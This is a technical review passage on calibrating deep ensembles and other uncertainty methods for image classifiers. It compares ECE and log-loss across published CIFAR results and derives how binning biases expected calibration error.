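Scaling hardly changed the DenseNet-121 ensemble, probably because averaging had already cancelled its members' overconfidence almost exactly. For DenseNet-100, scaling improved ECE but made log-loss worse. This can happen because Wu and Gales chose the temperatures to minimise ECE, whereas most researchers minimise log-loss. In a separate test, Wu and Gales calibrated an ensemble of each architecture and then averaged all four with fitted weights. The combination was again slightly underconfident, and scaling it with one more temperature lowered its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012 and its log-loss from 0.577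 to 0.570.

### Averaging first and calibrating afterwards

Rahaman and Thiery's remedy, which they call pool-then-calibrate, averages the members' probabilities and then fits one temperature to the result on held-out images. In their experiments the best temperature was always below 1, which means the averaged predictions were underconfident. Scaling all the members' logits by one shared temperature before averaging, with the temperature chosen so that the average scores well, worked about equally well. This left each member slightly overconfident, and averaging removed that overconfidence.

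Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, confirmed on image, graph, tabular and text data that applying a temperature before averaging performs comparably to applying it after. However, only a temperature applied before averaging can change the predicted class, because it alters how much weight a confident member has against several less confident ones. They also found clear benefits from tuning the temperature for the ensemble as a whole instead of for each member.

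Tuning for the ensemble requires held-out images that no member has trained on. This rules out holding back different images for each member, a common way of making members more varied. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose partly overlapping held-out sets as a compromise.

### Cheap ensembles whose members barely differ

Both the lower log-loss and the lower confidence depend on disagreement, so an ensemble of near-copies should score about the same as one network. This matters for methods that try to avoid the cost of a full ensemble. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives all members one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ has only two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the matrix

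$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. Four members of a ResNet-18 need 11.22 million parameters in total, compared with 11.17 million for one ordinary network and 44.71 million for a deep ensemble of four.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with its alternatives on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This difference is zero if all members predict the same probabilities.

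| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
| Dropout, 4 passes | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

The deep ensemble's members disagreed most, and it had the best scores. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and it scored much like the single network. Zamyatin and colleagues then trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where they could compare the members directly. BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical predictions and weights, while the members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time. It took 61 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network, because every member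 processed every training image.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to a deep ensemble. A small part of weight space can still contain very different networks, so the measured disagreement is stronger evidence that BatchEnsemble's members behave alike. They measured it on a ResNet-18 trained for 75 epochs. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs, but did not measure disagreement. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the larger networks, but have not repeated their measurements at that scale.

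The members of other lightweight ensembles do differ enough to change both accuracy and calibration. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) describes a method for transformers in which members share one large network and each adds a small set of its own weights. On CIFAR-100, adding members made the ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated, because the networks were already underconfident.

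## The view that calibration error and log-loss together rank the methods

An ensemble can become more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time, so researchers need some way to decide whether it has improved. They usually report accuracy, ECE and log-loss, and prefer methods that do well on both ECE and log-loss. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), ECE had become the default measure of calibration in industry and research. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report a calibration error with log-loss.

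### The case for reporting both

Log-loss is hard to game because it is a proper scoring rule, but its values are difficult to interpret. A log-loss of 0.66 means the geometric mean probability assigned to the true class is 0.52, and a log-loss of 0.79 means it is 0.45. A user cannot work out from either figure how far to trust a prediction made with confidence 0.9. ECE is easier to interpret because it is an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

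Each score also makes up for a weakness of the other. Log-loss penalizes the classifier that answers "ship" to every picture, even though its ECE is zero. ECE detects the underconfidence that averaging calibrated networks can cause. A researcher who looked only at log-loss would see that averaging improved it and might never fit the temperature that improves it further.

Both scores take little computation. On CIFAR-100 they need only the labels and the 100 predicted probabilities for each of the 10,000 test images. Checking a method against the exact posterior requires a sampler that takes a great deal of computation.

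The main argument is that users need good probabilities, whatever produced them. If predictions of "90% likely to be benign" are right only 70% of the time, a doctor gains nothing from knowing that they came from a faithful approximation to a posterior. Scoring only the probabilities applies the same standard to a sampler, an ensemble and a single rescaled network.

This is convenient because the methods researchers run on CIFAR often depart from the theory behind them. Maddox and colleagues, for example, started SGLD from networks already trained with SGD and had to multiply its noise by 0.0005. Without this change, training diverged even at learning rates around $10^{-7}$. A sampler with so little noise has no guarantee of converging to the posterior, but researchers can still measure how good its predictions are.

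### The SWAG paper as a model case

Maddox and colleagues' comparison is a careful example of the practice. They trained three architectures on each dataset: VGG-16, an older design with 16 layers; PreResNet-164, which is much deeper; and WideResNet-28x10, which has fewer but wider layers. They reported means and standard deviations over three runs. They tuned each method's settings on the last 5,000 training images and computed ECE with 20 bins.

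The baselines include stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which uses the single network at the centre of SWAG's Gaussian. SWAG-Diagonal keeps only the variance of each weight, and K-FAC Laplace is a Laplace approximation with a compressed curvature matrix. The table gives log-loss and then ECE for three of the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Method | PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 |
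|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.9465 / 0.1012 | 0.7958 / 0.0479 | 0.1294 / 0.0166 |
| SWA | 0.7370 / 0.0700 | 0.6684 / 0.0684 | 0.1075 / 0.0087 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.6770 / 0.0175 | 0.6134 / 0.0220 | 0.1064 / 0.0080 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0.6837 / 0.0239 | 0.6150 / 0.0322 | 0.1077 / 0.0047 |
| SWAG | 0.6595 / 0.0587 | 0.6078 / 0.0113 | 0.1122 / 0.0088 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 0.7881 / 0.0158 | 0.7692 / 0.0379 | 0.1210 / 0.0060 |
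| SGLD | 0.6981 / 0.0363 | 0.6780 / 0.0296 | 0.1289 / 0.0192 |

Maddox and colleagues describe ECE as the absolute gap in each bin, averaged "over all bins". Read literally, this gives a bin of 20 images as much weight as a bin of 8,000. But for details they refer readers to Guo and colleagues, whose definition weights bins by size.

The published values also suggest that ECE was not computed as an unweighted average over bins of equal width. SWAG's ECE for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 is 0.0053, so with an unweighted average the gaps in all 20 bins would sum to only 0.106. A network that is 96% accurate puts few images in its low-confidence bins. In a bin of 50 images where about half the predictions are right, chance alone produces a typical gap of 0.06, and two such gaps would exceed that total. Probably, then, either the bins were weighted by size or each bin held the same number of images,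 which makes the weighted and unweighted averages equal.

### Where the two scores agree

Eight methods have both scores in all six combinations, except that dropout has no result for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. That makes 161 pairs of methods to compare. The method with the lower log-loss also has the lower ECE in 126 of them, or 78%, compared with about half if the two scores were unrelated.

ECE and log-loss agree most on the largest differences between methods. Ordinary SGD has the worst log-loss in all six combinations and the worst ECE in four. SWAG improves on SGD in both scores every time, often by a lot, so either score could be used to choose between the two. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, SWAG lowers log-loss from 1.7308 to 0.9480 and ECE from 0.1870 to 0.0395.

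The scores are much less reliable for identifying the best method. The same method ranks first on both scores in only three of the six combinations. K-FAC Laplace is in 19 of the 35 pairs that the two scores rank differently, and each time it has the better ECE and the worse log-loss.

### Where they part

For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, log-loss ranks SWAG ahead of SWAG-Diagonal, and SWAG-Diagonal ahead of K-FAC Laplace. ECE ranks the three in the reverse order. The difference in ECE between SWAG and SWAG-Diagonal is 0.035, about seven times the standard deviation between runs, but this does not show that the difference exceeds the estimation error of ECE itself.

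Accuracy explains part of this. K-FAC Laplace makes the network's confidence more realistic but barely changes its accuracy, which is 78.51% compared with 78.50% for ordinary SGD. SWAG builds on the averaged weights, which classify better to begin with, and reaches 79.90%. A more accurate network can have a lower log-loss even if it is less well calibrated.

But accuracy does not explain the difference between SWAG and SWAG-Diagonal. SWAG-Diagonal classifies 80.18% of the images correctly, slightly more than SWAG, and its ECE is less than half as large, but its log-loss is 0.024 worse. The log-loss gap is less certain than the ECE gap, since SWAG-Diagonal's log-loss has a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs. If the gap is real, it must come from something that neither accuracy nor ECE measures.

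One possible explanation is that SWAG's confidence separates its correct predictions from its errors more sharply. The other is that SWAG gives the true class a higher probability when its top prediction is wrong. The first effect occurs in the earlier example of two calibrated members, where averaging them lowers log-loss and raises ECE without changing accuracy.

ECE can be misleading without the other scores, as it is for WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Replacing SGD with SWA raises accuracy from 80.76% to 82.40% and lowers log-loss from 0.7958 to 0.6684, but it also raises ECE from 0.0479 to 0.0684. Someone who chose by ECE alone would reject SWA, even though it improves the classifier and requires no extra computation at test time.

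SWAG does not always have the best log-loss either. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, its log-loss is 0.1122 and SWA's is 0.1075, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs. Their ECEs are nearly equal, at 0.0088 and 0.0087. The SWA network was already close to calibrated, which probably left little overconfidence for SWAG to remove. SWAG also needs 30 passes through the network, while SWA needs only one. The claim in the caption to the paper's main figure that SWAG "consistently outperforms alternatives" is too strong for this case.

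On VGG-16, averaging the networks that SGD passed through also beat SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to them. Log-loss was 0.1881 against SWAG's 0.2016 on CIFAR-10, and 0.8979 against 0.9480 on CIFAR-100. SWAG did better on both larger architectures, so even a ranking by log-loss alone depends on the architecture.

### SWAG against deep ensembles

Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles, using PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100.

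| Method | Training runs | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Deep ensemble, 3 networks | 3 | 0.6922 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Ensemble of 3 SWAG models | 3 | 0.6178 |

The ensemble of three networks classified 82.1% of the images correctly, about two percentage points more than SWAG, but had a higher log-loss. Maddox and colleagues attribute this to SWAG's much better calibration. That is plausible, because a single SGD network of this kind has an ECE of 0.1012 and averaging three of them may not remove all the overconfidence. However, their ECE table has no row for deep ensembles, so the explanation rests on log-loss and accuracy. SWAG's own ECE of 0.0587 is also among the higher values for this architecture.

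Maddox and colleagues describe the five-network ensemble as competitive with a single SWAG model, which needs a fifth of the training. With equal training, three SWAG models beat three ordinary networks by 0.074, but SWAG needs more computation at test time. Neither calibration error nor log-loss measures training or test-time computation. Maddox and colleagues recommend SWAG mainly when training time is limited and prediction time is not.

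### A sampler that wins on ECE and loses on log-loss

The practice has changed little since 2019, even where researchers have replaced ECE. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025) tested a sampler on clothing images, celebrity faces and chest X-rays. They reported accuracy, log-loss and adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the predictions.

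Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains a population of networks, on CIFAR in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*. They first train with an ordinary optimiser and then let the population explore from there. In each round, every network gets a random push and follows the gradients through one pass of the training data. The algorithm then weights each network by how well it fits that data. If a few networks hold most of the weight, it draws a new population in which heavily weighted networks appear several times and others disappear. The final prediction is a weighted average.

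With tens of thousands of training images, tiny differences in fit per image add up, and a single network can end up with all the weight. Millard and colleagues found this happened when they introduced the data gradually in the standard way. They therefore raised the likelihood to the power $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training images, so the weights depend on the average fit per image instead of the total. They acknowledge that the sampler no longer targets the true posterior but defend the change by its predictive results, which is the pragmatic argument for these scores.

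| Method | CIFAR-10: log-loss / ECE | CIFAR-100: log-loss / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.4285 / 0.0657 | 1.7668 / 0.1953 |
| SWAG | 0.4256 / 0.0653 | 1.7245 / 0.1920 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.2537 / 0.0544 | 1.1692 / 0.1411 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.3086 / 0.0499 | 1.2124 / 0.1001 |

The deep ensemble and the sampler both have lower log-loss and ECE than a single network. Of the two, the ensemble has the lower log-loss on both datasets, while the sampler has the lower ECE. Millard and colleagues explain that the ensemble makes competitive predictions but that its probabilities match the outcomes less well, which mostly restates the ECE result. A fuller explanation would start from the ensemble's higher accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 was 76.34%, compared with between 71% and 72% for the sampler. An advantage of about five percentage points can easily outweigh worse calibration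 in the log-loss.

Millard and colleagues also argue that the sampler's better calibration has practical benefits. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each method could tell CIFAR-10 images from those of other datasets. The sampler did better than the ensemble on all four test sets. On CIFAR-100, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.904 for the sampler and 0.888 for the ensemble. Log-loss favoured the ensemble, so this result gives some support to reporting ECE. But the detector used an energy score computed from the logits, whereas ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, so better calibration may not explain the sampler's advantage.

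SWAG barely improved either score in this table, although it reduced ECE by almost four fifths for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 in the original paper. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Millard and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a falling learning rate for their CIFAR networks. Comparing methods by name can be misleading because the scores reflect the particular implementation as much as the method.

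### Current figures for ensembles that share weights

Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, report the same scores for an ensemble whose members share almost all their weights. Each member has its own output layer and normalization layers. The normalization layers multiply every feature by a number between 0 and 1, so the members rely on the same features to different degrees. Because all members train on the same images with the same loss, ordinary training does not push them to differ. Suteu and Şerban therefore add a penalty that encourages each feature to be important to only some members, and a single setting controls how few.

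They call log-loss their primary proper score and report ECE as a measure of calibration. All ensembles in the table have four members, and each cell gives accuracy, log-loss and ECE. MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once, and Packed Ensembles divide a network's channels into separate smaller networks. The fine-tuned version turns a single trained network into a normalization ensemble with a little extra training.

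| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.0% / 0.238 / 0.035 | 75.1% / 1.016 / 0.093 | 81.2% / 0.736 / 0.078 |
| BatchEnsemble | 92.9% / 0.257 / 0.031 | 71.2% / 1.236 / 0.116 | 82.3% / 0.835 / 0.130 |
| MIMO | 94.0% / 0.228 / 0.033 | 75.3% / 0.962 / 0.069 | 80.2% / 0.822 / 0.028 |
| Packed Ensembles | 94.3% / 0.178 / 0.007 | 76.4% / 0.858 / 0.041 | 83.9% / 0.678 / 0.089 |
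| Deep ensemble | 95.1% / 0.156 / 0.008 | 78.2% / 0.800 / 0.018 | 83.0% / 0.602 / 0.033 |
| Normalization ensemble | 93.9% / 0.185 / 0.007 | 77.8% / 0.826 / 0.016 | 84.4% / 0.584 / 0.051 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 94.1% / 0.180 / 0.0085 | 76.9% / 0.831 / 0.0209 | 80.2% / 0.663 / 0.0131 |

For a single network and a deep ensemble of four, the ResNet-18 scores on CIFAR-10 differ from those measured by Zamyatin and colleagues by at most 0.004 in log-loss and 0.001 in ECE. Both scores therefore seem to be reproducible when the architecture and training are similar, which is encouraging for using them to rank methods.

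Comparing ECE across papers is riskier because ECE depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and Maddox and colleagues used 20. Suteu and Şerban ran their experiments in the TorchUncertainty library, which defaults to 10 bins of equal width (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.calibration.calibration_error*).

Suteu and Şerban copied most of the baselines in this comparison from a 2023 paper on Packed Ensembles. They reran the single network and the deep ensemble for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 because the published values looked anomalous. Their own results are averages of three runs, but the copied results have no measure of spread. On ResNet-18, the normalization ensemble's ECE is lower than the deep ensemble's by 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on CIFAR-100. These differences are no larger than the normalization ensemble's standard deviation between runs. The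 deep ensemble's advantage in log-loss is much larger than the variation between runs, so only the log-loss comparison is informative for ResNet-18.

The conflict between ECE and log-loss is clearer for WideResNet on CIFAR-100. The normalization ensemble has the best accuracy and log-loss, but its ECE is 0.051, compared with 0.033 for the deep ensemble. The conflict is sharper for MIMO, which has a much lower ECE than a single network but a worse log-loss and lower accuracy. BatchEnsemble shows why it is useful to have both scores, since it is more accurate than the single network but has considerably worse log-loss and ECE.

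Suteu and Şerban attribute such conflicts to a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Using WideResNet on CIFAR-100, they varied the setting that controls how widely members share features and found that the ensemble moved steadily along this trade-off. The setting also changed how much the members' predictions differed, measured as the members' average log-loss minus the log-loss of their averaged prediction. They suggest choosing the setting according to how much risk an application can tolerate.

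The trade-off does not appear everywhere. Suteu and Şerban also fine-tuned a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that had already been trained on a larger dataset. On CIFAR-100, their method matched the deep ensemble's accuracy of 93.12% and had lower log-loss (0.247 compared with 0.261) and ECE (0.0145 compared with 0.0286). The two methods are easy to compare here because their accuracy is equal and one is better on both scores.

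When ECE and log-loss conflict, reporting both does not rank the methods, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned ensemble has the lower ECE (0.0131 versus 0.051), but the ensemble trained from scratch has the lower log-loss (0.584 versus 0.663). The common practice could be defended by using log-loss to rank the methods and ECE as a diagnostic, which fits Suteu and Şerban's choice of a primary score. The ensemble trained from scratch would then rank higher, and its higher ECE would be a reason to try recalibrating it before use.

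## How binning biases expected calibration error

The ten predictions worked by hand earlier had an ECE of 0.01, 0.09 or 0.25, depending only on the choice of bins. Two effects cause such differences, and both also occur on a test set of 10,000 images. Overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel inside a wide bin, which makes ECE too low. In a bin with few images, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, which makes ECE too high. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both effects when it introduces binned ECE.

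To separate the two effects, we need to know what ECE is an estimate of. Let $C$ be the confidence of a prediction, and let $a(c)$ be the share of correct answers among all predictions with confidence $c$, if the supply of test images were unlimited. The true calibration error is the average distance between the two:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|a(C) - C\bigr|.$$

A finite test set cannot give $a(c)$ separately for each level of confidence, so ECE estimates this quantity with bins.

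### Cancellation inside a bin makes ECE too low

Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its images have confidence 0.82, and the network gets 87% of them right. The other half have confidence 0.88, and the network gets 83% right. The network is underconfident by 0.05 on the first half and overconfident by 0.05 on the second, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. More test images would not reveal the error, because both averages would converge to 0.85.

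Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can only hide calibration error in this way and never add to it. With unlimited images, the binned error is

$$\text{TCE}_{\text{bin}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C \in B_m)\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(C) - C \mid C \in B_m\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The absolute value is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Within each bin, therefore,

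$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(C) - C \mid C \in B_m\bigr]\Bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|a(C) - C|\; \mid C \in B_m\bigr].$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(C \in B_m)$ and summing over the bins gives the binned error on the left and the true calibration error on the right, so $\text{TCE}_{\text{bin}} \le \text{TCE}$.

Binned and unbinned calibration error are equal if the network errs in only one direction within each bin. This is true of a network that is overconfident at every confidence level, and ordinarily trained CIFAR networks are probably close to this case. Cancellation within bins matters more after temperature scaling, which fits one number to remove the general overconfidence and probably leaves a mixture of small errors in both directions.

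The proof also shows that splitting bins never lowers the binned error. Cutting 10 equal-width bins in half gives 20 equal-width bins, so with unlimited images, 20 bins would never give a lower value than 10. No such rule holds between 15 and 20 bins, because their edges do not line up.

In the worst case, binning can hide almost all of the calibration error. For any choice of bins, Kumar and colleagues constructed an example with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. All confidences in the example are close to 0.5. The network is always right in the lower part of each bin and always wrong in the upper part, so each bin's average accuracy matches its average confidence, even though the two differ by about 0.5 at every single confidence. A real network is unlikely to behave like this, but ruling it out requires assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, which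 a finite test set cannot confirm.

They also looked for the effect in real networks. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a VGG-16 network with 64.3% accuracy. Of 50,000 labelled images, they used 20,000 to recalibrate the network, 5,000 to choose bins holding equal numbers of images, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose with more bins. They concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, which are never smaller than ECE, but ECE itself followed the same pattern on ImageNet.

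The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10. Kumar and colleagues had 8,000 images left for measurement, and their network was 93.1% accurate, so the error they were trying to measure was much smaller. They call the ECE result inconclusive because the error bars were large. A rise in measured ECE as bins get smaller also doesn't prove cancellation, because smaller bins contain more sampling error, which would raise the measured ECE of even a perfectly calibrated network.

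### Sampling error makes ECE too high

Take a bin of $n$ images in a perfectly calibrated network, all with confidence $p$. The network gets each one right with probability $p$. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the bin's accuracy has mean $p$ and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The average gap between accuracy and confidence is zero, but ECE uses the absolute gap, which is positive whenever the two differ at all. If $n$ is not too small, the gap is close to normally distributed. For a standard normal variable $Z$,

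$$\mathbb{E}|Z| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,dz = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80,$$

so the expected absolute gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc} - \text{conf}\bigr| \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a bin of 100 images with confidence 0.7, the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.037, even if the network is perfectly calibrated. Jensen's inequality applies again, but this time it raises the expected result, because the random error is inside the absolute value.

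ECE is the weighted average of these gaps. Two examples show how large ECE can get for a perfectly calibrated network, each with 10,000 images, the size of a CIFAR test set. In the first, 15 equal-mass bins (bins holding equal numbers of images) all have an accuracy of 0.95. The second uses equal-width bins and is more like a good CIFAR-10 network. Its top bin holds 9,000 images with an accuracy of 0.995, and the other 1,000 images are spread over ten bins with an accuracy of 0.7.

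| Bins | Images per bin | Accuracy | Expected gap | Share of images | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-mass bins | 667 | 0.95 | 0.0067 | 1.0 | 0.0067 |
| Top equal-width bin | 9,000 | 0.995 | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 0.0005 |
| Ten lower equal-width bins | 100 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 0.1 | 0.0037 |

The expected ECE is about 0.007 in the first example and about 0.004 in the second, although the true calibration error is zero in both. In the second example, 10% of the images account for almost 90% of the expected ECE.

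The first example is also close to the largest value possible. If bin $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the $N$ images and has accuracy $p_m$, then the expected ECE of a calibrated network is

$$\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)} \;\le\; 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy over the whole test set. The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the concavity of $p(1-p)$. Equality requires bins of the same size and the same accuracy, which no real network has. This ceiling is useful because it needs only the accuracy, the number of bins and the number of images, all of which papers usually report.

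The upper bound grows with the square root of the number of bins. At an accuracy of 0.95, it is 0.0055 for 10 bins, 0.0067 for 15 and 0.0078 for 20. Papers on CIFAR use all three bin counts, so the expected calibration error reported for a perfectly calibrated network could differ by about 0.002 between two papers because of the bin count alone.

Equal-mass bins look worse than equal-width bins in the table only because the two examples describe different networks. Sorting the second network's images into 15 equal-mass bins lowers its expected ECE from 0.0042 to about 0.0035, because the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence then fill one or two large bins instead of ten small ones.

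Weighting the bins by size, as ECE does, reduces the error from small bins but does not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty estimation for neural networks, describes the weights as compensating for the bias that unequal bins cause. In the second example, the unweighted average gap over the eleven bins would be 0.033. The weights reduce the error by a factor of eight, to 0.004, which is still large compared with the differences that papers report.

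*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that binned ECE is also statistically biased when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared, and that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small compared with the number of images.

### Published CIFAR-10 values beside these figures

Published ECE values for good methods on CIFAR-10 are often between 0.005 and 0.009. SWAG had an ECE of 0.0053 with PreResNet-164 and 0.0088 with WideResNet, and K-FAC Laplace had 0.0060 with WideResNet. Deep ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks had 0.007 in one recent paper and 0.008 in another. In the second example above, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.004 on average, so sampling error could account for much of the published values.

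How much chance variation surrounds the expected value also matters. The absolute value of a normal variable has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60$ times $\sigma$. With equal-mass bins of equal accuracy, the standard deviation of ECE is therefore

$$\frac{0.60\,\sigma}{\sqrt{M}} = 0.60\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which does not depend on the number of bins. At an accuracy of 0.95 it is 0.0013. In the second example it is about 0.001, so a perfectly calibrated network would usually have an ECE between 0.002 and 0.006.

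The lower published values are indistinguishable from perfect calibration. For SWAG on PreResNet-164, with an accuracy of about 96% and 20 bins, the ceiling is 0.007, and the measured value of 0.0053 is below it. A value such as 0.0088 probably includes some real miscalibration, but the amount is uncertain, and a difference of 0.001 between two methods in this range means very little.

Many papers give error bars that leave out the error due to the particular test set. Maddox and colleagues, for example, trained each network three times and reported the standard deviation of ECE over the runs. This measures how much the result depends on the random initialization and the order of the training images, but all three networks are scored on the same 10,000 test images. If the test set happens to contain a few more ambiguous pictures of cats than usual among the images that networks classify with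 fairly high confidence, every run will lose accuracy in the same bins, and the standard deviation will not reflect this shared error.

Averaging over more runs shortens the error bar but does not remove the bias either, because each run's ECE is a sum of absolute values that chance has pushed upwards. The average of three runs is too high by about the same amount as the ECE of a single run.

Resampling the test images, as in the bootstrap, shows how much ECE varies with the choice of images but not how biased it is. Resampled test sets tend to have a higher ECE than the original because resampling adds random variation to what the original sample already had. Log-loss, unlike ECE, is an ordinary average over images, so its expected value on a test set of any size equals its true value.

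### Well-calibrated networks suffer most

So far the network has been perfectly calibrated. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, worked out the general case. If the true gap in a bin is $\mu$ and the sampling error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the measured absolute gap follows a folded normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with its negative half reflected onto the positive side. Its mean is

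$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\Bigl[1 - 2\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\mu = 0$ this reduces to the factor of 0.80 derived above. For larger gaps the excess quickly disappears.

| True gap | Expected measured gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80σ | 0.80σ |
| 0.5σ | 0.90σ | 0.40σ |
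| 1σ | 1.17σ | 0.17σ |
| 2σ | 2.02σ | 0.02σ |

When the true gap is large, chance moves the measured gap up about as often as down and the errors average out, but when the true gap is small, a move in either direction makes the absolute gap larger. ECE also responds little to improvements near zero. In the table, reducing a true gap from 0.5σ to zero lowers the expected measured gap by only 0.1σ.

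Gruber and Buettner compute $\sigma^2$ by adding the variance of confidence within the bin to $p(1-p)$ and dividing by $n$, which treats the bin's accuracy and mean confidence as independent. In a calibrated network the two are positively correlated, so the variance of confidence should be subtracted instead. In narrow bins this variance is so small that the difference hardly matters.

ECE depends on the size of the test set because $\sigma$ shrinks as the number of images grows. Gruber and Buettner proved, within the normal approximation, that the expected estimate falls at a decreasing rate as images are added, and that it falls fastest for well-calibrated networks. Simulated models with known calibration behaved as predicted. For a calibrated network with an accuracy of 0.95 and 15 equal-mass bins, the expected ECE is 0.0067 on 10,000 images, 0.0095 on 5,000 and 0.021 on 1,000. Tuning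 on half of the test set and scoring on the other half therefore tends to give a higher ECE than scoring on all of it.

Gruber and Buettner tested five CIFAR-10 networks: LeNet-5, DenseNet-40, a Wide ResNet and two versions of ResNet-110. They measured calibration on test sets of different sizes and divided each result by the value at 10,000 images. An unbiased measure would stay at 1, but ECE was systematically higher on small test sets. This was a mild test because none of the networks had been recalibrated, so most of their calibration gaps were large compared with the sampling error. The value at 10,000 images is also somewhat biased, so dividing by it understates the increase.

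Because the sampling bias in ECE depends on how well calibrated a network is, it also affects estimates of how much recalibration helps. Before temperature scaling, the gaps between a network's confidence and its accuracy are large, and its ECE has almost no sampling bias. Scaling shrinks the gaps and brings the bias near its maximum, so ECE understates the improvement. Gruber and Buettner found that the estimated benefit of recalibration generally grew with the size of the test set, and that recalibration sometimes appeared to make a network worse when measured by ECE on small test sets.

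In Guo and colleagues' 2017 study, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.0460 to 0.0083. With 15 bins and the network's error rate of 6.21%, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.0075. On CIFAR-100, the scaled network had an ECE of 0.0126, and the corresponding limit is 0.014. The scaled networks may have been better calibrated than their ECE suggests. But errors of opposite sign can cancel in scaled networks, so the true error may equally be higher. ECE alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

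### Measuring the bias by simulation

Measuring the total bias requires networks whose true calibration error is known. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated such networks from the published outputs of ten real ones, four trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted a beta distribution to describe how often each level of confidence occurred and a simple regression curve to describe how accuracy depended on confidence. Together, the two curves determine the simulated network's true calibration error exactly.

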